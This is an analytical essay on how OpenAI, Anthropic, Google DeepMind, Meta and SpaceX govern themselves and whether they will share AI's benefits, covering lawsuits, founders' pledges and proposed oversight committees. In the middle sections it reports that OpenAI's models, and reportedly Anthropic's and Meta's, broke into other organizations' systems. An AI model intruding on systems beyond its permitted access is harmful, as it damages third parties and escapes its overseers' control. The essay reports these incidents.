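OpenAI promised to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward its mission. It completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, so the first report should have come out by late October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September and seems not to have done so since. The agreement gives no calendar date, which leaves some room to argue about when the report is late. The public has no official account of how OpenAI thinks the benefits of its technology are being distributed.

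The campaigners may not press for one either. Their review lists eight governance topics that the report should cover, from the meaning of "safety and security" to the effect of a stock market listing, but none concerns prices, access or the division of profits. They separately want OpenAI to show that the Foundation is giving money away fast enough and to the right causes. That would cover the charity's grants, but not the much larger sums that pass between OpenAI and its customers, staff and investors.

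Anthropic has no such agreement with an attorney general, but it has published a report of this kind, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The report measures the company against five goals, the last being that "AI's benefits are shared by everyone", and closes with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei promises a new edition every year. Her examples include health workers in Burkina Faso who used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards and spotted 25,000 pneumonia cases.

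Stories like this show that useful AI reaches some poor countries, but not how many people go without it or how the gains divide between users and shareholders. Anthropic also chose the goals and graded its own progress. If next year's report dropped the fifth goal, officials would have no promise like OpenAI's to use in demanding it back. Still, Anthropic has so far told the public more than OpenAI has, although only OpenAI is required to write a report.

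### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a private person who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million through an intermediary, tried to do what the attorneys general had decided not to do. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". His claims included breach of charitable trust (using charitable property for the wrong purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping gains that weren't rightfully theirs).

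Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an order undoing the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The order could have mattered most for distribution, because restoring the old structure in full might have brought back the profit cap.

The case ended on the question of whether Musk had sued in time. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that, counting back from 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for a third. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so closely involved in its early years should have known much sooner.

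On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors agreed with OpenAI that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed his claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether anyone had taken a charity's property. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", which may fairly describe Musk's motives but doesn't address his accusation.

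Time limits are a particular problem for anyone who wants to stop a company from drifting from its mission, because a plaintiff who waits until the harm is obvious may already be too late. In 2019 a lawsuit against OpenAI would have looked premature, since the company had a new profit cap, almost no profits and a nonprofit board in full control. By 2023 it had promised Microsoft tens of billions of dollars, but the steps that made this possible were several years old. California gives its attorney general more time, ten years, to bring this kind of case against a charity.

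Bonta could in theory still challenge the restructuring itself. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI having told him every material fact, and he reserved all his other rights. If documents from Musk's trial revealed an important omission, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. He has given no sign of wanting to challenge the restructuring, and a court seems less likely to undo it with each new investor.

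Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times Australia reported only this promise in Musk's own case. It also reported that xAI had appealed to the same court in a separate case that accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers. Even if Musk wins his appeal, the court would probably have to send the case back to the lower court before anyone ruled on what OpenAI did.

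### Laws that don't need a charity

Public officials can also use laws that apply to every company. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, 2026, as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face hack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

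CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Bonta called the hack one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. That is a weak defense, but it suggests other possible defendants. Neither claim depends on OpenAI's charitable past, so Bonta could bring similar ones against Anthropic or Meta, whose models have also broken into other organizations' systems.

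In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI had signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held stakes.

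A law can also make a company's own promises enforceable, but the company may respond by promising less. California's AI safety law, SB 53, exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks the safety framework it published to comply with the law. OpenAI published that framework in May 2026 as a separate document, narrower and less strict than its existing voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits in the older policy to having outsiders test its models, but in the new one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy also covers models OpenAI uses internally, while the new one deals largely with those it releases. Not For Private Gain regards this as a retreat. OpenAI could reply that any sensible company words a legal obligation more carefully than a statement of intent. If so, lawmakers who want companies to share their gains would do better to write the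 obligation themselves than to enforce whatever the companies volunteer.

None of these laws requires a company to share the benefits of its AI. They let regulators punish a lab for endangering people, deceiving customers or hiding a conflict of interest from investors, but an honest, careful lab can charge high prices and pay all its profits to a few thousand shareholders without breaking any of them.

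### Why the other four companies are harder to reach

Bonta and Jennings could bargain over OpenAI's structure because OpenAI began as a charity and wanted to change what the charity owned. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable charity in their past. xAI needed only its shareholders' approval to drop its benefit corporation status in 2024. If Anthropic's public benefit fund is a charity, an attorney general could supervise its spending but would gain no power over Anthropic itself, because the fund's shares carry no ordinary votes.

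Even with a charity, enforcement depends on an official who is willing to act. Bonta and Jennings both spent more than a year on OpenAI, but their successors may have other priorities or worry more about losing an employer. Officials also need to know that something has gone wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI realized that its own models were behind it, and LASST discovered xAI's change of status by reading corporate filings. People without standing to sue can still find and disclose such problems, and the petition of April 2025 shows that an official may listen.

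No official has a duty to enforce Anthropic's mission. A teacher in Malawi could sue the company's directors only if she owned enough of its stock, alone or with others.

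## Stated motives and how to test them

When nobody can sue, people outside a company have little to go on except what its leaders say they want. Nearly all leaders of frontier labs say that AI should benefit everyone, and some surely mean it, but whether they mean it is a separate question from how far the public can rely on what they say.

### From a wish to a contract

Calder, the hypothetical AI company whose founder holds 10% of the value and 51% of the votes, has a model that diagnoses diseases. Its founder's motive is to get poor people good medical care, and only she knows how strong that motive is or what competes with it. When she tells a conference that the model should reach everyone, she makes a public statement, and no single event could show that she had gone back on it. If she says that Calder will give the model to 1,000 rural clinics by the end of 2028, she makes a promise,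 and in 2029 people can count the clinics. Calder makes a binding commitment when it signs a contract that lets the clinics sue if the model doesn't arrive.

She may be sincere at the conference and still leave the clinics with nothing. She could die, or sell her shares to someone who doesn't care. Her values could also stay the same while the cost of serving the clinics rises, perhaps from $5 million a year when she spoke to $500 million because computing power has become so scarce. Someone who sincerely wants to help the poor can then talk herself into believing that they will gain more in the long run if Calder beats its rivals first.

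The contract works even if she never cared about clinics and signed it only to impress recruits, just as people who resent taxes still pay them. But a contract covers only what its drafters anticipated, and this one might guarantee the clinics the 2028 model but not the much better one Calder releases in 2030. Sincerity matters most where the rules leave people discretion, and the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have a great deal of it.

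### Five tests

Five questions help to show how much weight a company's words can bear:

1. Is the statement specific enough that someone could describe an event that would break it?
2. Does it cost the speaker anything?
3. Has it stayed the same over time, especially after it became expensive to keep?
4. Can outsiders check whether the company is doing what it said?
5. Can anyone enforce it?

The question about cost bears most directly on motive. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company sincerely wants to share its gains. Sincere companies say so perhaps 95% of the time. Insincere ones might say so 90% of the time, because it helps with recruiting and keeps regulators friendly. Hearing the statement should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 51%.

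Now suppose the company irrevocably gives away a tenth of its stock. If 40% of sincere companies would do that and only 5% of insincere ones, the estimated probability that the company is sincere should rise from about 50% to 89%. By Bayes' rule, the gift multiplies the odds of sincerity by 8 (40/5). The statement multiplies them by only about 1.06 (95/90). Insincere companies would make it almost as often as sincere ones, so it is almost worthless as evidence, even when it is true.

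A statement can fail all five tests and still be honest. It just gives the public no reason to rely on it.

### OpenAI's Charter and its newer principles

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gets over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity.

Most of what OpenAI's Charter says about concentrating power is hard to violate, because OpenAI never defined how much concentration is undue. It could sell a government exclusive access to a model and argue that the resulting advantage was not undue. The Charter's statement that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity is also misleading as a description of the law, since the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must balance humanity's interests against shareholders' on everything except safety and security.

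The Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and to help it instead, is far more specific. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Keeping the promise could cost OpenAI most of its business, so it does well on cost too. But the promise applies only if the rival gets close before OpenAI does, so a company that believes it is in the lead will never think it has to act on it. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

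Altman's (2026) newer list of principles, *Our principles*, published in April, doesn't include the promise to stop and assist. He wrote more loosely that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) compared the list with the Charter and highlighted its newer emphasis on society learning to live with each level of AI as it arrives. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company hasn't withdrawn anything. Altman did promise to be open about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, and explaining where the older promise now stands would be an easy way to keep his word.

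Altman's first principle is that OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". He proposes to do this by putting AI in everyone's hands and making sure that AI labs don't make the key decisions alone. As The Decoder noted, he doesn't propose having many competing providers. OpenAI could satisfy this version of decentralization by supplying AI to every person on earth, even if it owned all of it. Altman also uses the principles to explain OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power, which he says come from a belief in universal prosperity. That may well be the reason, but a company that only wanted to be very large would make the same purchases.

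### Eight years of "widely and evenly"

American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax filing. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) collects OpenAI's versions. The early ones included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities", which OpenAI soon dropped. Three other elements lasted until the filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025.

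| Tax years | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Safety | Benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | Yes | "Safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Yes | "Safe AI technology", and AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes |
| 2024 | No | No | No |

OpenAI's mission is now only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, was the first to notice that OpenAI had removed the word "safely". He wrote that the company was putting profits ahead of safety, and he expects it to be hard to hold either board accountable for a goal that isn't in its mission. That worry is somewhat overstated, because the attorneys general got a separate safety rule into the company's certificate of incorporation.

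No such rule replaced the words about distribution. For eight years OpenAI told the tax authorities that it wanted AI's benefits to be spread as widely and evenly as possible, and an outsider could at least try to measure that spread. AI could benefit all of humanity without spreading the benefits evenly, for example by making a billion rich people much richer and everyone else slightly better off.

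The phrase about financial return is a different case, because removing it made the statement more accurate. OpenAI had been selling stakes to investors since 2019, so by 2023 the claim to be "unconstrained" was at best half true. By removing the phrase, OpenAI also belatedly admitted that its situation had changed.

OpenAI's reply, which Gioino quotes, is that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". The Charter is good evidence for this. OpenAI has used almost the same wording as the short mission statement there since 2018, so it didn't invent the short version to please investors during the restructuring. The company used two descriptions of its mission for six years and then kept the vaguer one.

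### A billion dollars out of two hundred

In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs. Because this statement gives an amount and a time frame, outsiders can compare it with the Foundation's tax filings, although the filing for 2025 reached the press only this month.

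The Foundation seems likely to do what Taylor said. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), it approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and had already paid out several hundred million dollars. The nonprofit used to spend far less. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit company, and it made only $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

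The plan does much worse on cost, since $1 billion is about half a percent of the Foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion. The 5% rule for private foundations would require roughly $10 billion a year, but it doesn't apply because the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy explained. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has committed to health and AI resilience, while Altman thinks AGI may be weeks away.

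There are ordinary reasons for a slow start. The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and nearly all its wealth is in the shares of an unlisted company. It also has few staff, and has been advertising more than 20 jobs, including one to run the grant process. A dozen people who tried to give away $10 billion in a year would probably waste a lot of it. So one slow year is weak evidence of reluctance, but a slow third year would be much stronger evidence if the shares were listed and the staff in place by then.

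Where the money goes also matters. The OpenAI Foundation's first large program gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups, all in the United States, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In April the Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences. These grants support good causes, but they don't change who owns or profits from AI.

A $250 million program from May comes closer. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, say the Foundation will fund research on whether AI's value ends up with workers, firms, customers, governments or owners of capital. They also want to test ways of sharing that value, including public wealth funds, heavier taxes on capital and "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms". OpenAI's profit cap was such a mechanism until the company removed it.

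The program could be a costly signal because of losses that its budget doesn't show. If a grantee designs a tax on AI profits and governments adopt it, the shares held by the Foundation, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff will lose value. It would reflect very well on the Foundation's directors if they funded that work and kept funding it when the results became inconvenient.

Grants are also only part of the mission, and no tax form requires OpenAI to report whether its product serves humanity as its founders intended. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that this question is as important as the money, which people tend to focus on.

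### What Anthropic's founders have pledged

Anthropic's legal purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, is about as specific as OpenAI's. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's prospectus also warns that some decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The warning may have put off a few investors. But it also protects Anthropic if investors later sue, so a well-advised company would have included it even if its stated purpose were insincere.

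Dario Amodei has been much more explicit about inequality than Anthropic's charter is. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his long January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", a passage that Fortune (2026) reported. He pointed out that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at its height, even though most of AI's economic effect was still to come. He also wrote that all seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

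The prospectus allows a fairly good estimate of what the pledge is worth. After selling some stock in the listing, the founders kept about 1.67 billion shares, counting options and stock units, according to figures in Financial Express. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth $139 billion, and the pledged 80% comes to $111 billion. The Paypers gives a rounder $150 billion for the founders' combined stake, which would make the pledge worth $120 billion. If the founders keep the pledge, each will still have about $4 billion.

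A gift of that size would easily pass the test of cost, but so far the founders have given up very little of it. Dario Amodei votes 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, and gifts to such funds are irrevocable. Even if all of those shares came from him, they would fulfill only about 2% of his pledge.

The pledge's terms are also loose. In the essay, the founders pledged 80% of their *wealth*, while The Straits Times describes the pledge in the prospectus as 80% of their Anthropic *equity*. The founders have just turned almost $2 billion of equity into cash, so the difference already matters a little and will matter more as they sell. Press accounts of the prospectus mention no deadline, list of charities or contract.

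The founders' pledge to give away money probably doesn't bind them. American courts generally won't enforce a bare promise to make a gift. Some have enforced pledges to a particular charity that had relied on the money, but these founders haven't publicly named one. Putting the pledge in a prospectus adds some legal weight, because investors can sue over false statements there. But the prospectus says only that the founders *have pledged*, which will still be true if they later change their minds. Shareholders would also struggle to show that they lost money as a result of Amodei keeping his own.

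The founders may still keep their word. All seven made the same public pledge, and any who broke it would be embarrassed in front of the other six. A founder who wanted to remove the doubt could transfer the shares now to a charity she doesn't control.

The motives behind employees' pledges are harder to judge. Because Anthropic matches the pledges three to one, the company's other shareholders bear most of the cost. An engineer who pledges half her vested stock still gives up a lot, which few people do for show. But she also gets more of the Class E shares that carry votes on special matters.

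This result is odd given Amodei's own argument. In a passage quoted by the blogger cyanbane, he wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". At Anthropic, people who pledge their wealth keep their power or gain some. In February, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was collecting in AI companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Fortune (2026) reported. When his company listed its shares in November, it deliberately gave him and six colleagues 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

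Anthropic justifies this in its prospectus by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders also have to agree among themselves, and they don't choose most of the board. Both limits are fair points in the structure's defense, but the change still went in the wrong direction when judged against Amodei's words about power.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

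Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. This is as vague as its rivals' missions, but the lab has backed it with one action. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, and since 2022 anyone has been able to use its predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free. Scientists in poor countries can use them as easily as scientists at Harvard. The lab was less generous with the next version, AlphaFold 3, in 2024. It withheld the code for six months and then released it only for noncommercial use, while Alphabet's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, worked on commercial uses.

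Google made a more specific promise about money in 2004, when its founders told investors that they intended to give a charitable foundation about 1% of the company's equity and profits "in some form". One percent of Alphabet's 2024 profit would be around $1 billion. Because "in some form" might include free advertising and employees' time, it is nearly impossible to tell whether the company has kept the promise.

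Mark Zuckerberg's statements about releasing Meta's models openly have changed. In 2024 he argued that open release would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, in a letter on what he called personal superintelligence, he still wanted everyone to have it but wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. He gave safety as the reason, and it may be the real one. But Meta was also spending much more on its models by then and had more to lose by giving them away.

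Zuckerberg has pledged a larger percentage than Anthropic's founders. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes during their lives. They chose to give mainly through a limited liability company that they control, which can invest in businesses and pay for political advocacy as well as make grants. Like Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg expected to keep his voting power at Facebook for a long time.

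Elon Musk often predicts that AI and robots will give everyone a "universal high income". He hasn't said who would pay it, and SpaceX hasn't promised it. His record on charity is easier to check. In 2012 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. The Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos's *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) reports that his foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, and that more than three-quarters of it went to another nonprofit he had founded, which runs schools in Texas.

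Musk's foundation had about $16 billion in assets, so it gave roughly 2.5%. Private foundations generally have to distribute about 5%, but they can make up a shortfall the following year, so this doesn't prove that it broke any rule. The 2.5% is also about five times the percentage that the OpenAI Foundation plans to give. However, the foundation holds only a small part of Musk's fortune, and he still owns nearly all of that fortune fourteen years after signing the pledge.

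### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

People have less reason to sound noble in private messages and personal notes than in public statements. *Musk v. Altman* and the surrounding dispute made many such writings public, but the jury decided the case on time limits, and nobody ruled on what the writings meant.

Each side accused the other of acting for money. Oakland Review of Books' *The billionaires' duel at the courthouse* (2026) retells Musk's claim that Altman and Greg Brockman had corrupted a charity to enrich themselves. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that Musk and other critics were spreading a false narrative because they "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which came from neither side, argued that the founders chose a nonprofit because they believed a commercial owner of AGI would harm the public.

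An email from January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, bears on that last claim. Ilya Sutskever told Musk and the others that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it would be fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had never insisted on openness. It does show that, and also that the founders wanted to share the benefits. But in the same period, OpenAI was telling the tax authorities that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, when at least some of its leaders already expected to stop.

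The emails from 2017 are mostly about control. OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving, and the founders discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control and to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that he could end up with absolute power over AGI. In the same email, they told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

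Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In 2017, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken these lines out of context, and that Brockman wrote them during a hard negotiation in which Musk was demanding control.

The notes are good evidence both that Brockman thought about getting rich and that he worried about doing wrong. People who want money often want other things too. Musk looks no better, because a founder who asked for most of the equity in 2017 is not a convincing witness for the view that OpenAI should always have remained a charity. At the trial, he also accepted that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI.

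Lawyers and publicists on both sides chose which documents to publicize, so the selection isn't neutral. Still, strikingly little of the best-known material concerns who would receive the money. The founders argued at length over who should control AGI, but they seem to have agreed that everyone should benefit and not discussed it further.

### What the companies ask governments for

Companies that say governments should spread AI's gains can also lobby for laws that would do so. Lobbying costs money, and such laws would bind the company even if its leaders later changed their minds. A company's lobbying is therefore better evidence than an essay of what it is prepared to accept.

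OpenAI has so far only made proposals. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) offered ideas for sharing prosperity, and the company reported receiving more than 400 responses. In June, OpenAI (2026) also put Altman's five principles at the top of its public policy agenda. Altman wrote only that governments "may need to consider new economic models". OpenAI lost nothing by raising these ideas for discussion and can drop them at any time.

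Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he argued for progressive taxation and suggested that governments might aim it at AI companies in particular. That would be expensive for Anthropic. In October 2026, however, The Next Web reported that the bill Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress dealt with dangerous models, not taxation. Politico had obtained and published the draft. Under it, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would have needed no license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

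Safety advocates called Anthropic's private draft bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic answered that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. A private draft is unusually revealing because the company chooses the exact rules it would like to live under. But it is also an opening position, and companies will usually accept more than they first propose.

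The draft doesn't show that Amodei was insincere about inequality, since a bill about catastrophic risk wouldn't normally include a tax. It is more relevant to the question of power. State officials have so far done more than Congress to restrain AI companies, and a federal law that overrode too many state rules would leave the companies answerable to fewer people. Whether Anthropic's bill would have done that depends on wording that Anthropic now says it got wrong.

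Political donations are larger and easier to trace. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors a single set of national AI rules over separate state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers included Brockman, who gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor stricter rules. Meta set up its own political funds for state elections. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, in which AI was a minor issue, mainly to help elect Donald Trump.

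Anthropic's donation fits what it says about safety, and the company was willing to fund a fight against much richer opponents. Supporters of Leading the Future answer that dozens of conflicting state laws would slow American companies and eliminate jobs, which is also a claim about who benefits. But the two groups were fighting over safety rules and which governments should write them, and neither has made a tax on AI profits its main cause.

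## Ways to strengthen internal governance

A company that is sincere about sharing AI's gains could bind itself to that goal much more tightly than any of the five has so far. How hard that would be depends largely on who has to agree. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) sort reforms into three levels. A lab can publish its rules and decisions on its own, almost immediately. A contract that lets an outsider stop the lab requires a willing outsider and a board that will sign it, and a law requires a legislature to pass it. They recommend only publication for now, because debates about AI tend to stall over details.

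### Extending the mission-only rule

OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security issues, but they can weigh it against profit when they set prices or pay dividends. Deleting the words "safety and security" from the rule would require them to put the mission first in every decision.

Barring directors from ever considering shareholders' interests is probably too blunt a rule for a company with outside investors. Nearly every dollar OpenAI pays out to shareholders could have gone toward cheaper access instead, so directors bound by the rule would struggle to justify an ordinary dividend. Fried and Reiter point out that mission-driven bodies control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but none of those companies has investors to satisfy.

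A narrower reform would leave the directors' duties unchanged and give a committee of guardians a veto over a short list of decisions about who benefits from AI. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already gets its approval right from a contract, so a second contract could probably create a similar right over distribution without a shareholder vote. The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company would have to sign it, and most directors sit on both. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can't simply impose such a clause now, but they could ask for it if OpenAI wants to change the restructuring agreements before it lists its shares.

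Anthropic's founders could win a shareholder vote on a similar rule by themselves, but they would also need the board's support. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no guardians, so their founders would first have to create some. None of the five companies gives a guardian a specific veto over distribution.

### A draft clause and a $50 billion refusal

A clause for OpenAI might read:

> The company needs written approval from the Foundation's Distribution Committee before it (a) gives one customer or a closed group sole use of a frontier model for more than 90 days, (b) raises a price or withdraws a service in a way it expects to cut off more than five million people, or (c) pays shareholders more than 2% of the company's value in a year. Committee members consider only the mission, including how widely people share in its benefits, and not shareholders' financial interests. No member sits on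 the company's board, works for the company or owns its shares. The committee decides within 60 days and publishes its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the company may go ahead. Over any five years, refusals may cost shareholders other than the Foundation at most 6% of the value of their shares, as estimated by an independent valuer. A refusal that would take the total over this limit needs the approval of a majority of those shareholders.

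Suppose five drug companies want a ten-year exclusive license to an OpenAI model that designs medicines. The contract would add $100 billion to OpenAI's value, while selling the model to every qualified laboratory would add $36 billion. Choosing the broader sale would therefore cost OpenAI's owners $64 billion. The Foundation, with its estimated 22% stake, would bear about $14 billion of that, and the other shareholders would bear about $50 billion.

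The present rules let the directors weigh the money against the mission and sign the contract, unless the model is dangerous enough to make the license a security matter. The draft clause would require them to send the contract to the committee, whose economists estimate that competition among laboratories would save patients $90 billion.

Committee members have to ignore the other shareholders' $50 billion, but they should count the Foundation's $14 billion, because it would pay for grants. Approving the deal serves the mission better only if a dollar of grants does more than about 6.4 times as much good as a dollar saved by patients. The committee rejects the deal because some patients would have to go without the medicines if it were approved.

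At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, the other shareholders' stakes are worth about $975 billion, and 6% of that is $58.5 billion. The refusal stands, but it leaves the committee only $8.5 billion for other refusals over the rest of the five years.

Investors and staff would be angry if the deal didn't go through, but they might well accept it. An employee with $10 million of stock would be about $500,000 poorer than if it had. By contrast, OpenAI's employees risked losing the whole value of their shares in November 2023, and they had an offer from Microsoft.

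Fried and Reiter's warning that rivals without safeguards will take the business is also weaker for exclusive sales than for safety. An AI company that refuses exclusive deals can still sell its model, whereas holding back a dangerous one leaves the market to others. If the drug companies went to Meta instead, they couldn't buy the monopoly they wanted, because other laboratories could still use OpenAI's model.

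Fried and Reiter worry that guardians will do too much, and they recommend a kill switch. The limit in the last paragraph of the clause is meant to address the same worry, but it leaves the guardians in place and lets investors know in advance how much they could lose.

It also gives managers a way to cheat. They could propose an outrageous contract that they didn't much want, let the committee use up its allowance by refusing it, and then propose the one they did want. Counting only offers that a buyer had already signed would make this harder. The valuer's estimate could also decide whether a refusal stands. If he put the total cost at $76 billion instead of $64 billion, the refusal would go to a shareholder vote, which the committee would almost certainly lose. OpenAI could also avoid the clause entirely with an 89-day license that it kept renewing, unless the clause counted renewals.

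### Staff, lawyers and information

The committee in the example could refuse only because its own economists had checked the numbers. If it had relied on the company's sales team, it might have heard that patients would save very little.

The OpenAI Foundation seems to have nobody who does this kind of work, and outsiders don't know whether its board has its own lawyers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether the board does, and to report how much money and how many staff it gives the safety committee, so that outsiders can track the figures from year to year.

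A stronger arrangement would give guardians a fixed budget, lawyers who don't also represent the company, and the right to read any document and question any employee without a manager present. Twenty investigators might cost $20 million a year, or about 0.01% of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth. The Foundation could hire them without asking investors, so it depends mainly on whether its directors want to. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have given its guardians a staff like this.

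A company could still make its guardians ineffective by giving them too much to read and too little time. After the Hugging Face hack, outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If the checking time kept shrinking, people could see that the checks were becoming a formality.

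### Trustees chosen partly by outsiders

When members of an oversight body choose their own successors, their views can all drift in the same direction, and nobody outside can correct them. Anthropic's Trust is supposed to have five trustees. The existing trustees could choose three and let outside bodies choose the other two, perhaps a national academy of sciences and an international health or consumer organization.

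The two outside appointees couldn't outvote the other trustees, but they would see the same papers and could disagree publicly. If vacancies left only three trustees in office, as seems to have been the case for part of 2026, the two outside appointees would be a majority.

Anthropic's trustees could promise to elect an outside body's nominee as a trustee. They may not need anyone's permission to do so, since they already elect new trustees, but making the promise binding would mean changing the trust agreement. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could make a similar promise about their own board.

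Neither has done so, and choosing the outside body would be difficult. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year after March 2026, so many respectable charities and universities receive its money or hope to, and they might nominate someone agreeable to the foundation. A government agency wouldn't need the money, but it might want a trustee who favored its contracts. Spreading the seats among several countries and barring the appointing bodies from taking grants would reduce both problems, though the trustees still wouldn't be chosen by a vote of all humanity, which nobody can hold.

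### Publishing the rules

People can't tell how strong an oversight body is if they don't know who can remove it. The contract that gives OpenAI's safety committee its powers was still unpublished in September, and outsiders have had to guess at the rules for ending Anthropic's Trust.

Each company could publish the full agreements, including which votes count toward removing a guardian, and announce any change within ten days. This would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about how its models work. Investors who had signed a confidential agreement might have to consent, but otherwise the company could act alone, so a refusal would suggest that it doesn't want the terms known.

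Rosenbacke and colleagues add a useful test of whether a published rule means anything. The company should name who makes the decision, say when the rule took effect, give a number that others can check, and say whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. They would rather a company report that it has stopped nothing so far than describe its process.

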